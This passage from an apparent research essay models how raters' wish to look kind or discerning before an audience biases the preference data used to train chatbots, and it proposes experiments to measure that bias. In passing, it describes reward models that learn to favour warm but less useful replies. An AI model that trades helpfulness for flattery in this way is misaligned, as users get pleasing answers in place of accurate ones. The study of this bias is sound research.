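Politeness could also keep people quiet, as it may have done for one user of the bench-building robot, though that robot was in the same room as the user. Shao and colleagues did not vary who would see users' corrections, and neither did the experiments on training dogs or playing the ultimatum game. So none of this research tests whether people change their corrections to chatbots to manage how they come across, and any claim about how common this is would be a guess.

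If people correct a chatbot to teach it, their corrections should depend on whether they expect it to remember the conversation. Someone who expects it to forget has reason to correct only the mistakes that get in the way of the current task, while someone who expects it to remember has reason to correct small mistakes too, and perhaps to exaggerate how much they matter. People training an AI similarly turned down offers that others would have taken. If users resemble the participants in *Opting In?*, most will not read about how a chatbot uses their corrections and will behave as if it were not learning, but a minority will read about it and start to teach. A developer who pooled both groups' corrections would be mixing two standards for what counts as a mistake.

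To test whether users correct a chatbot in order to teach it, a company could tell a random half of them, prominently enough that they notice, that their corrections will carry over to future conversations. It could separately vary whether a colleague can see the conversation. If people correct to teach, those told that their corrections carry over should correct more mistakes that don't affect the task at hand. If people also correct to look clever, those whose colleague can see the conversation should correct more mistakes that show off what they know.

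## Putting the rater's social motive into the reward model

A user who corrects a chatbot in front of a colleague may want both to fix the answer and to look clever. A system that learns from the correction needs a model of how people choose what feedback to give. In the usual models, feedback depends only on the value of the output and random error, so the colleague has no effect. Adding an audience takes only one more term, but using that term well is harder, partly because raters may change their behavior once they know how a developer interprets their ratings.

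### Feedback as a choice between options

Jeon and colleagues call their general formula reward-rational choice. Besides the reward r, it needs a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the robot behavior it stands for. The chance that someone chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

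When the options are two chatbot replies and each stands for itself, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The options people pass over also carry information. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moved would obey, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said that instead. The robot can infer that it should go somewhere by a dry route. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of any reward that would have made the person's choice more likely.

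This formula could account for an audience in two ways, and neither works well. Lowering β can't represent a consistent bias. Including the audience's approval in r can represent one, but the system is then trained to earn that approval. If raters prefer gentle replies because a manager is watching, the system will give gentle replies even to users no manager is watching.

The form of the formula is still useful. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming as little as possible about a person who, on average, gets within a fixed distance of the best available reward. The same derivation works if the person is aiming at a sum of two things, so we can add a term for the audience to r.

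### How a listener works back from words to the truth

Linguists already have a model with such terms. For spoken instructions, reward-rational choice is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, in which a listener infers why a speaker chose these words over others.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate the framework with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word and says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But "circle" fits only the blue circle, so in the model a speaker who means that object says "blue" only a third of the time. No single word fits only the blue square, and a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. If the listener thought each object equally likely beforehand, the chance that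 the speaker means the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

This speaker only wants to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave the speaker two more goals. In their running example, Bob asks Ann how good his poem was, and Ann privately thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts. Her utility for saying w is

U(w) = ω_inf × ln P(truth | w) + ω_soc × E(hearts | w) + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − cost(w)

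The first term measures how well Ann's words inform Bob. P(truth | w) is the probability Bob assigns to Ann's real opinion after hearing her, so the term is highest when he is certain of that opinion. The second term measures kindness by the number of hearts Bob then expects the poem to deserve. The third term is for self-presentation, where φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, and it rises with the probability that he sees it. The ω's are the weights on the three goals, and the cost term is higher for longer phrases.

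Some invented numbers show why the third term matters. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts, and ignore the cost.

| Ann says the poem was | Chance Bob gives to the truth | Hearts Bob expects | Informational term | Total with weights of 0.5 on informing and kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 90% | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| not terrible | 20% | 1.3 | −1.61 | −0.15 |
| amazing | 5% | 2.6 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

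With these numbers, no weighting of information and kindness makes "not terrible" the best choice. Ann should say "terrible" if she cares mostly about the truth and "amazing" if she cares mostly about Bob's feelings. But "not terrible" is a strange thing to say for someone with only one of those goals, so Bob can conclude that she has both. This gives Ann a reason to say it if she wants to seem honest and kind.

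Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people recruited online. Each read 12 short scenarios that gave the speaker's true opinion and a goal, and chose what the speaker would say from eight phrases: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work, participants chose more negations. Only the model with all three terms reproduced this preference, and it explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than the next-best version. The fitted weights were:

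| Speaker's goal | Informing | Kindness | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row, though nobody had mentioned it to the participants. But the three terms have different units, so a weight of 0.54 does not mean that people speak mainly to make themselves look good. Participants were also predicting what a character would say, which is easier than telling a real poet the truth. The eight phrases also made negation unusually prominent. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) let people and language models answer the same scenarios in their own words in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, and only 35 of the 527 answers that used an adjective to judge the work negated the adjective.

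### Why criticism is more informative than praise

In the full model, Bob jointly infers how good the poem was and what Ann was trying to do. The same reasoning applies to ratings. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are good, and 70% of its raters say what they think while 30% call everything good. Out of 1,000 ratings, 650 will be "good", and 500 of those will be deserved. A reply rated "good" therefore has a 77% chance of being good, and the chance that its rater calls everything good rises from 30% to 46%. A "bad" rating establishes both the quality of the reply and the kind of rater, because only a candid rater looking at a bad reply would give one.

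A flat discount on all ratings misses this asymmetry, and people seem prone to apply one. Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, asked one group whether they would hypothetically take actions such as donating $1 to a children's hospital, and gave another group the real choice. For the hospital, 75% claimed they would donate and 62% did. Other participants saw a sample of either claims or choices, then guessed how often people really took each action. They trusted claims less than choices, as they should have. But they didn't discount claims more for the actions where people exaggerated most, and they gave no extra weight to claims that were less virtuous than they had expected, even though people had no reason to fake those.

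Yet a separate group's ratings of how socially desirable each action was did predict where the exaggeration would be. The guessers apparently didn't use this knowledge, although it was available. Developers may make the same mistake if they judge by feel how generous raters were being.

### From a speaker to a rater

Nobody seems to have published a version of the polite-speech model for people who rate AI outputs. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to language models that were choosing what to say, so the AI was the speaker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) comes closer, arguing that paid annotators' working conditions can shift their preference labels, that a reward model can learn the shift, and that developers should test for it. The following formula, which explicitly includes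 the audience in the rater's choice, is therefore a proposal.

Let the rater's payoff from choosing response A be its value plus a social part:

U_A = r_A + λ × v × s_A

Here s_A is the social payoff, meaning what she gains in the audience's eyes by choosing A. Visibility, v, runs from 0 when the choice is private to 1 when it is public and traceable to her. λ is how much she cares about the audience. It works like an exchange rate: with λ = 0.8, one unit of social payoff in full public view makes up for 0.8 units of value. Using U in place of r in the choice formula gives

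P(A preferred to B) = exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B))

and dividing the top and bottom by exp(βU_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × [(r_A − r_B) + λ × v × (s_A − s_B)])

When v is 0, the social term disappears and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model remains.

This is much cruder than the model of Ann. It combines kindness and self-presentation in s, because a rater choosing between two replies has no equivalent of "not terrible" that would separate the two motives. It also assumes one audience, so a rater who wants to spare the chatbot and impress a manager would need a separate v and s for each. A wish to teach the system would need another term that doesn't depend on v.

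Visibility here means how visible the rater believes her feedback is, so v is above 0 for anyone who treats the chatbot as an audience. A rater's wish to think well of herself and her habits both persist in complete privacy, so the formula counts them as part of r. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of calculation and community convention, and people may follow a convention even when nobody is watching.

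### Equal courtesy and unequal courtesy

If a rater is equally courteous to a chatbot whatever it writes, s_A equals s_B, so her courtesy doesn't affect which of its two replies she chooses.

Star ratings work differently because she rates one reply at a time. Say she privately thinks a reply deserves q stars, loses ½(k − q)² in honesty by giving k stars, and gains g in social payoff for each star. She then chooses k to maximize

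−½(k − q)² + λ × v × g × k

which gives k = q + λ × v × g. With λ = 0.8, v = 1 and g = 1, every reply gets 0.8 stars more than she thinks it deserves.

The extra 0.8 does no harm in training as long as every rater adds it to every rating, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which replies are favored. But it misleads a developer who compares one chatbot's public ratings with another's private ones. It also hides differences at the top of the scale, where replies worth 4.2 and 5 stars would both get a 5.

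The more serious problem arises when the social payoff depends on the reply. Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. Reply A is warm and vague, and reply B points out a hole in the plot. The rater thinks A deserves 3 stars and B deserves 3.5. But marking down a warm reply feels unkind (g = 1), while nobody minds how she rates the blunt one (g = 0). In public she gives A 3.8 stars and B 3.5, so A now ranks above B. Asking her to compare the two replies directly goes wrong in the same way, because the social payoffs no longer cancel.

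### What a reward model learns from watched raters

For the same two replies, suppose β = 2, r_A − r_B = −0.5, s_A − s_B = 1 and λ = 0.8, which are also invented numbers. In private, the rater chooses the warm reply with probability sigmoid(2 × −0.5), or 27%. In public, the probability is sigmoid(2 × (−0.5 + 0.8)), or 65%.

| Visibility v | Raters who choose A | Gap a standard reward model infers |
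|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 35% | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 45% | −0.1 |
| 0.625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 55% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 65% | +0.3 |

The last column assumes that the developer knows β. A standard reward model has no social term, so it attributes raters' choices entirely to the replies. At v = 0.625 it would score A and B equally, although every rater privately prefers B. At v = 1 it would score A higher. Raters who honestly thought A better by 0.3 would produce the same data, so the public choices don't reveal the mistake. A developer would have to vary v to tell the two cases apart.

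Training then enlarges the error. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by τ, ideal training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward / τ). Suppose the chatbot started out equally likely to give either reply and τ is 0.1. Rewards learned from public feedback make A, the warm reply, about 20 times as likely as B, since exp(0.3 / 0.1) is about 20. The chatbot then gives A 95% of the time, although only 65% of the raters chose it. With rewards learned from private feedback, it would give A less than 1% of the time.

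Training also produces replies that raters never saw. If warmth earns social approval across many comparisons, the reward model will learn to value each unit of warmth as much as 0.8 units of quality, and training will sacrifice up to 0.8 units of quality for one more unit of warmth. The cheerful but less helpful chatbots that Meta trained on heart reactions fit this pattern, though people may simply like cheerful replies.

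An audience can also improve the ranking. If the person watching is an editor who respects raters for spotting plot holes, s_A − s_B might be −1, and only 7% of raters would choose the warm reply in public. The reward model would then rank the replies correctly but exaggerate the gap, inferring −1.3 when the true gap is −0.5. This matters when training weighs the gap against other qualities, such as accuracy or length.

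### Raters who care to different degrees

Some raters care a great deal about how they look and others hardly at all. This makes each rating less informative even if the social motives cancel out on average. Suppose the private value of replies has a variance of 1, and ordinary error, such as misreading, adds a variance of 0.5. The best estimate of a reply's value then moves by

1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

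points for each point that a rating is above average. If social motives add a further variance of 1, unrelated to value, the right weight falls to 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.40. A developer who still used 0.67 would overreact to every rating.

Asking more people helps only with the part of the social motive that differs from rater to rater. The next table gives the right weight for an average of several ratings, assuming the raters privately agree.

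| Raters per reply | Social motives all individual | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Adding raters helps when their motives are individual, because one rater's wish to seem kind offsets another's wish to seem demanding, and 100 raters together are almost perfectly reliable. Going from 10 raters to 100 barely improves reliability if they all feel the same pressure about the same replies. Raters who share a workplace, guidelines and a manager are probably closer to the right-hand column than a random sample of users.

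Pooling raters with different motives also complicates any correction. If half the raters of the two replies have λ = 0 and half have λ = 1.6, the average is still 0.8. In public, 27% of the first half and 90% of the second choose the warm reply, or 58% overall. A reward model infers a gap of +0.17 from these choices, and subtracting the average social effect of 0.8 gives −0.63 instead of the true −0.5. The ranking is right here, but the gap is a quarter too large because the sigmoid flattens out for the raters with the stronger social motive.

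### Raters who expect a discount

So far the raters haven't reacted to how the developer uses their ratings. Suppose a developer announces that it will subtract 0.8 stars from every public rating to allow for courtesy. A candid rater's 3 now counts as 2.2. To make it count as 3, she has to give 3.8, so the discount creates the inflation it was meant to remove. If everyone inflates by the same known amount, the developer can still subtract it and lose information only at the top of the scale. The loss can be worse when raters worry about what their ratings reveal about them.

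*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyzes an advisor who receives an imperfect signal about whether the truth is 0 or 1 and then reports to a decision maker. A good advisor wants the same decisions as the decision maker, while a biased one always wants the decision to lean toward 1. The decision maker does not know which kind she is, but he later learns the truth, revises his opinion of her, and asks her advice again.

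Imagine that the advisor is an annotator judging whether jokes about a religious group are acceptable, and that prejudiced annotators pass every joke. The developer starts by thinking there is an even chance that any given annotator is prejudiced. Fair annotators judge correctly 75% of the time and, for the moment, say what they think. By Bayes' rule, the developer's confidence that an annotator is fair changes as follows:

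| What the annotator says | If she proves right | If she proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 100% | 100% |
| Acceptable | 43% | 20% |

A fair annotator who correctly approves a joke loses standing, because prejudiced annotators would have approved it too. If she cares enough about her standing, she will start rejecting jokes she thinks are fine. That makes approving a joke even more suspicious, so prejudiced annotators also have more reason to reject jokes. Morris proved that when future advice matters enough compared with the current decision, advice conveys no information in any equilibrium, so the developer learns nothing about the jokes or the annotators.

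The good advisor in this model protects her reputation only so that her later advice will count. Annotators who want more work have a simpler reason to protect theirs, and Morris notes that the result for the first round doesn't depend on why the advisor cares about her reputation. Her advice conveys no information when a single decision matters little compared with her future. This describes paid annotation quite well, since one label among thousands matters far less to an annotator than keeping her account. The model also assumes that sending a message takes no effort, which fits clicking on a label, and annotators can't prove what they honestly thought of a joke.

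Other assumptions fit less well. The model assumes the decision maker will recognize the advisor next time, but most users who tap a heart have no reputation with the company to lose. The advisor in the model also can't be paid for accuracy, whereas a developer can mix in questions with known answers and reward annotators who get them right. Such questions work for facts and some rules, but not for tone or taste.

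The result requires a bias whose direction everyone knows. That may hold for sensitive topics, but probably not for whether a recipe is clear. If equal numbers of biased advisors lean toward 1 and toward 0, a good advisor can safely tell the truth. With more than two possible answers, though, Morris expects these opposing biases to push people toward the middle, which on a five-star scale would mean a lot of 3s. The result also weakens if good advisors like telling the truth, as many people do.

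Evidence from people suggests that social motives remove only part of the information in what they say. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared what college students said in private and in public about sensitive political and social questions. Concern for social image made their public answers differ from their private ones and made the public answers less informative. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, puts the loss at 30 to 50 percent. Those questions were chosen for their sensitivity, so ratings of ordinary chatbot replies should lose less.

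Tracking individual raters can still be worthwhile. Morris points out that reputation also makes biased advisors behave better and helps the decision maker identify them. Either effect can outweigh the good advisors' self-censorship.

### The cost of a wrong model of the rater

A developer who adds a social term has to decide what raters could have done and what they wanted, and may get either wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person can infer a worse reward than one a designer would have written by hand.

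Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about a person's options. For example, a shopper might buy expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both would infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations on small grid maps, the typical loss was zero for every type of mistake they tried. They also proved that some mistakes cancel on average when the person would make the same choice either way.

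A few types did severe damage. The worst occurred when the robot and the person each considered options that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best option. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst possible one and learns the opposite of what she wants.

Social pressure could produce mistakes like the one about the peanuts. If a rater feels that she can't give fewer than three stars while her manager is watching, a 3 is the harshest rating she can give. A system designed on the assumption that she could have given a 1 will treat the 3 as lukewarm.

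Too much suspicion can also make results worse. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared a system that took people's words literally with one that inferred the speaker's goals from them. Inferring goals helped a lot with instructions but made results slightly worse with descriptions. The system's model allowed for speakers giving false descriptions if those would lead to better decisions, but the participants almost always said things that were true.

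The same thing can happen with λ. In the public example, a developer who ignores the audience infers that the warm reply is better by 0.3, when it is worse by 0.5. Guessing that λ is 0.5 gives −0.2, which ranks the replies correctly. Guessing 1.6 gives −1.3, which is as far from the true value as the uncorrected estimate. Any guess between zero and twice the true λ improves the estimate. But if the raters were candid, any correction makes the estimate worse, and a large enough one reverses a correct ranking.

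Getting the direction of the motive wrong is even worse. Yoon and colleagues found that in their model, a speaker who wants to seem honest is harsher than one who is honest, and they suggest that a group could become overly critical this way. Suppose raters privately prefer the warm reply by 0.5 but choose the blunt one in public to look discerning, with the same λ of 0.8. The gap in the public data is then −0.3. A developer who assumes the raters were being kind subtracts another 0.8 and gets −1.1, which is twice as far from the true gap of 0.5 as the uncorrected figure.

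## Measuring the social part by changing who can see the feedback

A developer who corrects ratings for a social motive needs to know how strong it is, because a bad guess can do more harm than no correction. If all the raters worked under the same conditions, their ratings cannot supply that figure. Suppose a manager is watching and 65% of raters choose a warm, vague reply over a blunt one that points out a real problem. With β = 2, the extended choice formula turns that share into a total gap of 0.3 in favor of the warm reply. Many combinations of private value and social payoff add up to 0.3:

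| Private gap (warm minus blunt) | Social part | Total | Raters who choose the warm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 65% |
| −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 65% |
| +1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | 65% |

A million more choices from watched raters would make the total more precise and leave the split as uncertain as before.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias and bad habit. Even an observer who knows exactly what someone would do in every situation cannot work out the reward, because for any reward, some planner would produce the same behavior. A planner that ignores the reward and always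 produces that behavior is enough to prove this.

A rater who always chooses the warm reply may want warm replies, may choose them by reflex without wanting anything in particular, or may hate them and always do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations fit her choices perfectly, though the last is absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. All three explanations of the rater are about as short as any explanation of her behavior could be. A sensible account of someone's wants and biases is also hardly any shorter than its opposite, which only adds a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the sensible account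 is longer than the crude ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates.

They concluded that an observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Changing who can see the feedback does not remove this need, because private choices are behavior too. Someone could insist that raters show their true values in public, when they are on their best behavior, and are just lazy or spiteful in private. To rule this out, a researcher has to assume that a reply is worth the same to a rater whoever is watching, and that the social benefit of the rater's choice shrinks as fewer people can see it. These assumptions are weaker than a guess at λ, and the researcher can partly check them.

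### Two groups and one subtraction

All raters see the same pairs of replies. Before they see any, a computer randomly assigns each rater to a private or a public group. The researcher tells the private group that nobody will be able to link them to their choices, and tells the public group that certain named people will see each rater's choices next to her name. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in taste and diligence, so any large difference between their choices should come from what the researcher told them.

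Suppose 27% of the private group and 65% of the public group choose the warm reply, A, over the blunt reply, B. The easiest way to undo the choice formula is to convert each share to log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the share who chose A divided by the share who chose B:

private: ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −1.0 = β × (r_A − r_B)

public: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.6 = β × [(r_A − r_B) + λ × (s_A − s_B)]

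Subtracting the first line from the second gives

0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6 = β × λ × (s_A − s_B)

The social term is therefore 1.6. If β is 2, this equals 0.8 units of value, but the developer doesn't need to know β to see that the audience's effect is 1.6 times as large as the raters' private preference and in the opposite direction. Subtracting 1.6 from the public log-odds recovers the private ones.

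The experiment can't separate λ from the social payoff, since raters who care a lot about mild approval make the same choices as raters who care a little about strong approval. The estimate also applies only to this pair of replies. To correct a whole dataset, the developer would need many pairs to learn how the social term varies with features such as warmth. Even for one pair, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.2 when each group has 100 raters.

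### When the private group still imagines an audience

People can feel watched even when they are alone, as Fridlund's students perhaps did. Suppose raters in the private group behave as if visibility were 0.25 instead of 0. Then 35% of them choose the warm reply, their log-odds are −0.6, and the estimated social term is 1.2 instead of 1.6. The developer would underestimate the audience's influence by 0.4 and mistake that part for private taste.

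One check is to offer raters several degrees of privacy. Researchers could tell some raters that the company will store their choices without names, others that it will keep only group totals, and others that randomized answers will hide each choice even from the researchers. If support for the warm reply falls with each stronger promise, raters given the weaker promises still had some audience in mind. If support levels off, either no audience remains or no promise can remove the one that does, such as the rater herself. Asking raters afterward whom they had in mind would help, as it did in the Munich robot experiment.

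### When being watched makes raters more careful

An audience can also change how carefully people work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* identifies raters' working conditions as a possible source of bias, and a manager who reads their choices is one of those conditions. In the choice formula, extra care raises β. Suppose raters have no social motive and privately think A is better by 0.5. If being watched raises β from 1 to 2, A's share rises from 62% to 73%, and a researcher who ignored the change in care would mistake the increase for a social term of 0.5.

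Extra care pushes choices further from 50% in the direction they already lean. If raters share the same private preference, care alone can't turn a 27% minority into a 65% majority, but it can distort the estimate of the social term. Neutral items can correct for this. These are pairs in which one reply is clearly better and neither choice makes the rater look good or bad, such as two recipes, one of which leaves out the oven temperature. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the better recipe are 1.0 in private and 1.5 in public, which means the audience raised β by half. If β also rose by half for the warm and blunt replies, care alone would have moved their log-odds from −1.0 to −1.5. The public log-odds were 0.6 (65%), so the social term is 0.6 − (−1.5), or 2.1.

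Researchers could also record how long raters spend reading and show them some neutral pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in different sessions to find raters who have no real opinion, rewording items to find opinions made up on the spot, and randomizing the order to find raters who settle for the first acceptable answer. If watched raters agree with their own earlier choices more often, they are probably taking more care. The repeated pairs have to be neutral because raters who consistently chose the kinder response would also agree with their earlier choices.

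### When the audience changes the rater's opinion

A rater who expects an editor to see her choice may reread the short story, notice the hole in the plot and now prefer the blunt reply. Her new preference is sincere, but the subtraction would include this change of mind in the social term. A developer might well want to keep the change, because her second opinion is better informed.

To look for such changes, researchers could invite both groups back a week later and show everyone the same pairs in private. Watched raters who had been performing should move toward the private group's original choices, while those who had changed their minds should not. This shift would be good evidence of signaling. If watched raters kept their earlier choices, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might be acting from habit. People who trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept rejecting unfair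 offers after the training had ended, apparently for that reason.

### Students who thought their names would be shared

No published study seems to have run this experiment on ratings of AI outputs. The best precedent is Braghieri's research on political opinions. In three waves between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses used sliders from 0 to 10 to rate their agreement with 15 statements. Ten were sensitive, such as that the US government should pay reparations for slavery, and five were neutral, such as that the one-cent coin should be withdrawn. Other students had already said which answers were more acceptable on campus, so Braghieri could predict the direction of any shift.

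The private group read that nobody, not even the research team, would match their answers to their identity. The public group read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and that they didn't need to enter their names because the university's recruitment system already had them. In the 2023 wave, the screen then showed each student their own first and last name, according to Braghieri's registration, *PC 3* (2023). These details only hinted that other students would see the names. Other students never saw any, as Braghieri explained in *Political Correctness Part 1* (2023), the plan for the experiment.

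Public answers moved slightly toward the acceptable side. On the eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave, Braghieri found average shifts of 0.11 to 0.33 points. Only the largest shift, on whether racial microaggressions were an important problem, was clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. Answers to the neutral statements barely moved on average.

The loss of information was much larger, at 30 to 50%. Nobody can observe private opinions, so Braghieri measured the loss using facts that should be related to those opinions and that the audience could not have affected. Before learning who might see their answers, students had stated their political affiliation and decided how much of a possible $100 they would give to a charity. In 2023 the charity was Athlete Ally, which campaigns for transgender women to be able to compete in women's sports, and one of the sensitive statements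 was about the same issue. If the students' answers predicted these facts less well in public than in private, the audience had made the answers less informative.

The 30 to 50% figure refers to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A small shift in answers can cause a large loss of information, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the students are Democrats, and in private 80% of Democrats and 20% of the others agree with a statement. Each answer provides about 0.28 bits of information about whether the student is a Democrat. In public, agreement among the others rises to 35% while Democrats answer as before. Overall agreement rises by only 7.5 percentage points, but each answer now provides about 0.16 bits, a loss of 44%. A developer who checked only whether average ratings rise in public could miss most of this loss.

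Something similar probably happened on the two campuses. Orlando reports that independents and Republicans adjusted their answers more than Democrats did, which made the groups harder to tell apart. In an early draft based on the first wave, Braghieri attributed most of the loss to differences in how much students cared about their image, and only a little to different people giving the same popular answer.

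Braghieri also reports a measure that is easier to picture. Take one student who is a Democrat and one who isn't, and guess from their answers which is which. The table shows how often the guess would be right in the 2023 wave, where 50% is chance:

| Prediction | From private answers | From public answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat or not, from the sensitive statements | 82% | 75% |
| Donor or not, from the statement on transgender athletes | 83% | 73% |
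| Democrat or not, from the neutral statements | 57% | 60% |

By this measure, having an audience reduced the improvement over chance by a fifth to a third, which is less than 30 to 50%. Public answers about sensitive issues were still quite informative.

The neutral statements make it unlikely that the public group simply used the sliders differently. But they are a weak check on whether raters were careful, because ratings of them revealed very little about party even in private, and carelessness could not have lowered that much further. Recipes with a missing oven temperature would be a stronger check, since careful raters should nearly always get them right.

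The private group may not have been completely candid either. The comparison requires only that the public group worried more about its image. If some students in the private group also worried, the full loss was probably larger than the measured one.

### Public statements that predict private behavior

Public feedback can be informative even when people have a lot to gain from giving it. Angeli and Lowe (2025), in *Virtue Signals*, emailed 11,450 academics who used Twitter, posing as students who wanted to meet about graduate study. They randomly gave each student a distinctively Black or White name. Academics who had never tweeted about racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to agree to meet a Black student than a White one, while those who had were 1.9 points more likely. In a second study, 1,704 Americans decided how much of a $5 payment to give to the NAACP, a civil rights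 organization, and could then share one of its tweets. People who shared the tweet had given $2.24 on average, and the others $1.46.

The theory of signaling predicts that such statements become less informative when people gain more by making them. Angeli and Lowe tested this in three ways:

- They compared tweets from the five weeks after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when academics were under great pressure to speak out, with tweets from July to November. For each additional percentage point of an academic's tweets that were about racial justice, the gap in meetings between White and Black students was 0.17 points smaller for the earlier tweets and 1.2 points smaller for the later ones.
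- They compared tweets that academics wrote themselves, which bring the author more credit, with replies and shared tweets. Only the replies and shared tweets predicted how academics treated Black students.
- They compared sharing the NAACP's tweet with telling the researchers privately how much one supported the organization. Sharers had given $0.78 more than non-sharers, while strong private supporters had given $1.01 more than everyone else.

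All three results are in the predicted direction, but only the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it has other possible explanations. People's opinions about race may have changed during 2020, and nobody randomly assigned academics to tweet in June or in September. The third comparison is closest to the experiment that developers need, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about one time in five.

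Its design is still worth copying. Angeli and Lowe made everyone wait 30 seconds on both the sharing question and the private one, so that differences in attention would not be mistaken for differences in motive. They also made the two signals equally common. Since 13% of people shared the tweet, they counted only the 13% who reported the most support as strong private supporters. A rare signal and a common one divide people at different levels of support, so one can predict behavior better than the other even if nobody is pretending. A comparison of public hearts with private ratings would need the same matching, because hearts are so rare.

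Angeli and Lowe also asked 1,752 graduate students to predict the results of the email experiment. About half were too cynical, expecting the tweets to reveal almost nothing. A developer who made the same mistake would discard public feedback that is less informative than private feedback but still useful.

### A matching study of AI feedback

A study of AI feedback could use about 200 pairs of chatbot replies. In half the pairs, both replies would respond to a user's short story, business plan or account of a quarrel with a friend, and one would be kinder while the other was more useful. The other half would be neutral pairs, in which both replies had the same tone but one contained a factual error. Before the study, a separate group of people would say which choice in each pair would look better to each audience. Brownback and colleagues found that ratings of this kind predicted where people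 exaggerated, and collecting them first would prevent the researchers from explaining any result after the fact.

The experiment would randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would work in private. The second would know that a named reviewer, who decides whether they get more work, will see their choices. The third would know that three named fellow raters will see them. Raters might want to seem careful to a reviewer and kind to one another, so the two audiences could have different effects. Testing the chatbot itself as an audience would take a separate experiment with star ratings, because if raters were equally courteous to all its replies, comparisons between those replies would not show it.

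The audiences should be real. If a company tricks its paid raters, even with hints as mild as Braghieri's, they may not believe its next promise of privacy. All three groups should get the same pay and be told the same thing about whether their choices will train an AI, so that any wish to teach the AI is equally strong in each group.

Each rater would judge 20 of the pairs that pit kindness against usefulness and 10 neutral pairs, then see five of the neutral pairs again in reverse order. Before learning which group they are in, raters would also choose a gentle or a blunt assistant to help with a short task that affects their pay. This choice would serve the same purpose as the students' donations. If ratings predict the choice better in the private group than in the public group, the audience has made the ratings less informative.

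The number of raters needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose raters choose the kinder reply half the time in private, and their individual tendencies vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The study would then need about 270 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five points, after allowing for two comparisons with the private group. Recruiting 300 per group, or 900 in all, would leave room for dropouts. Detecting a rise half that size would take four times as many raters. Doubling the number of kind-or-useful pairs per rater would only reduce the 270 to about 220, because raters would still differ from one another.

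### Results that would count against signaling

The signaling view predicts that watched raters will more often make the choices that the separate group said their audience would admire. With 300 raters per group, the margin of error on the difference between the watched and private groups would be about three percentage points. If watched raters remembered and believed what they had heard about the audience but still chose the kinder reply as often as the private group, the result would rule out all but a small average effect.

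Even if the average change in ratings were near zero, some raters could have raised their ratings to look kind while others lowered theirs to look discerning. The choice of assistant would help detect this, because mixed motives should make public ratings worse at predicting that choice. If public ratings predicted it as well as private ones, that would be strong evidence against the signaling view, at least for replies like these.

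Some positive results would also count against it. If watched raters became better at spotting errors in the neutral pairs, and their choices on the other pairs changed no more than that extra care would explain, the audience would have made them more diligent without making them perform for it. If both audiences had the same effect even where the separate group had said the audiences would admire different choices, raters would seem to be reacting to being watched without tailoring their choices to who was watching.

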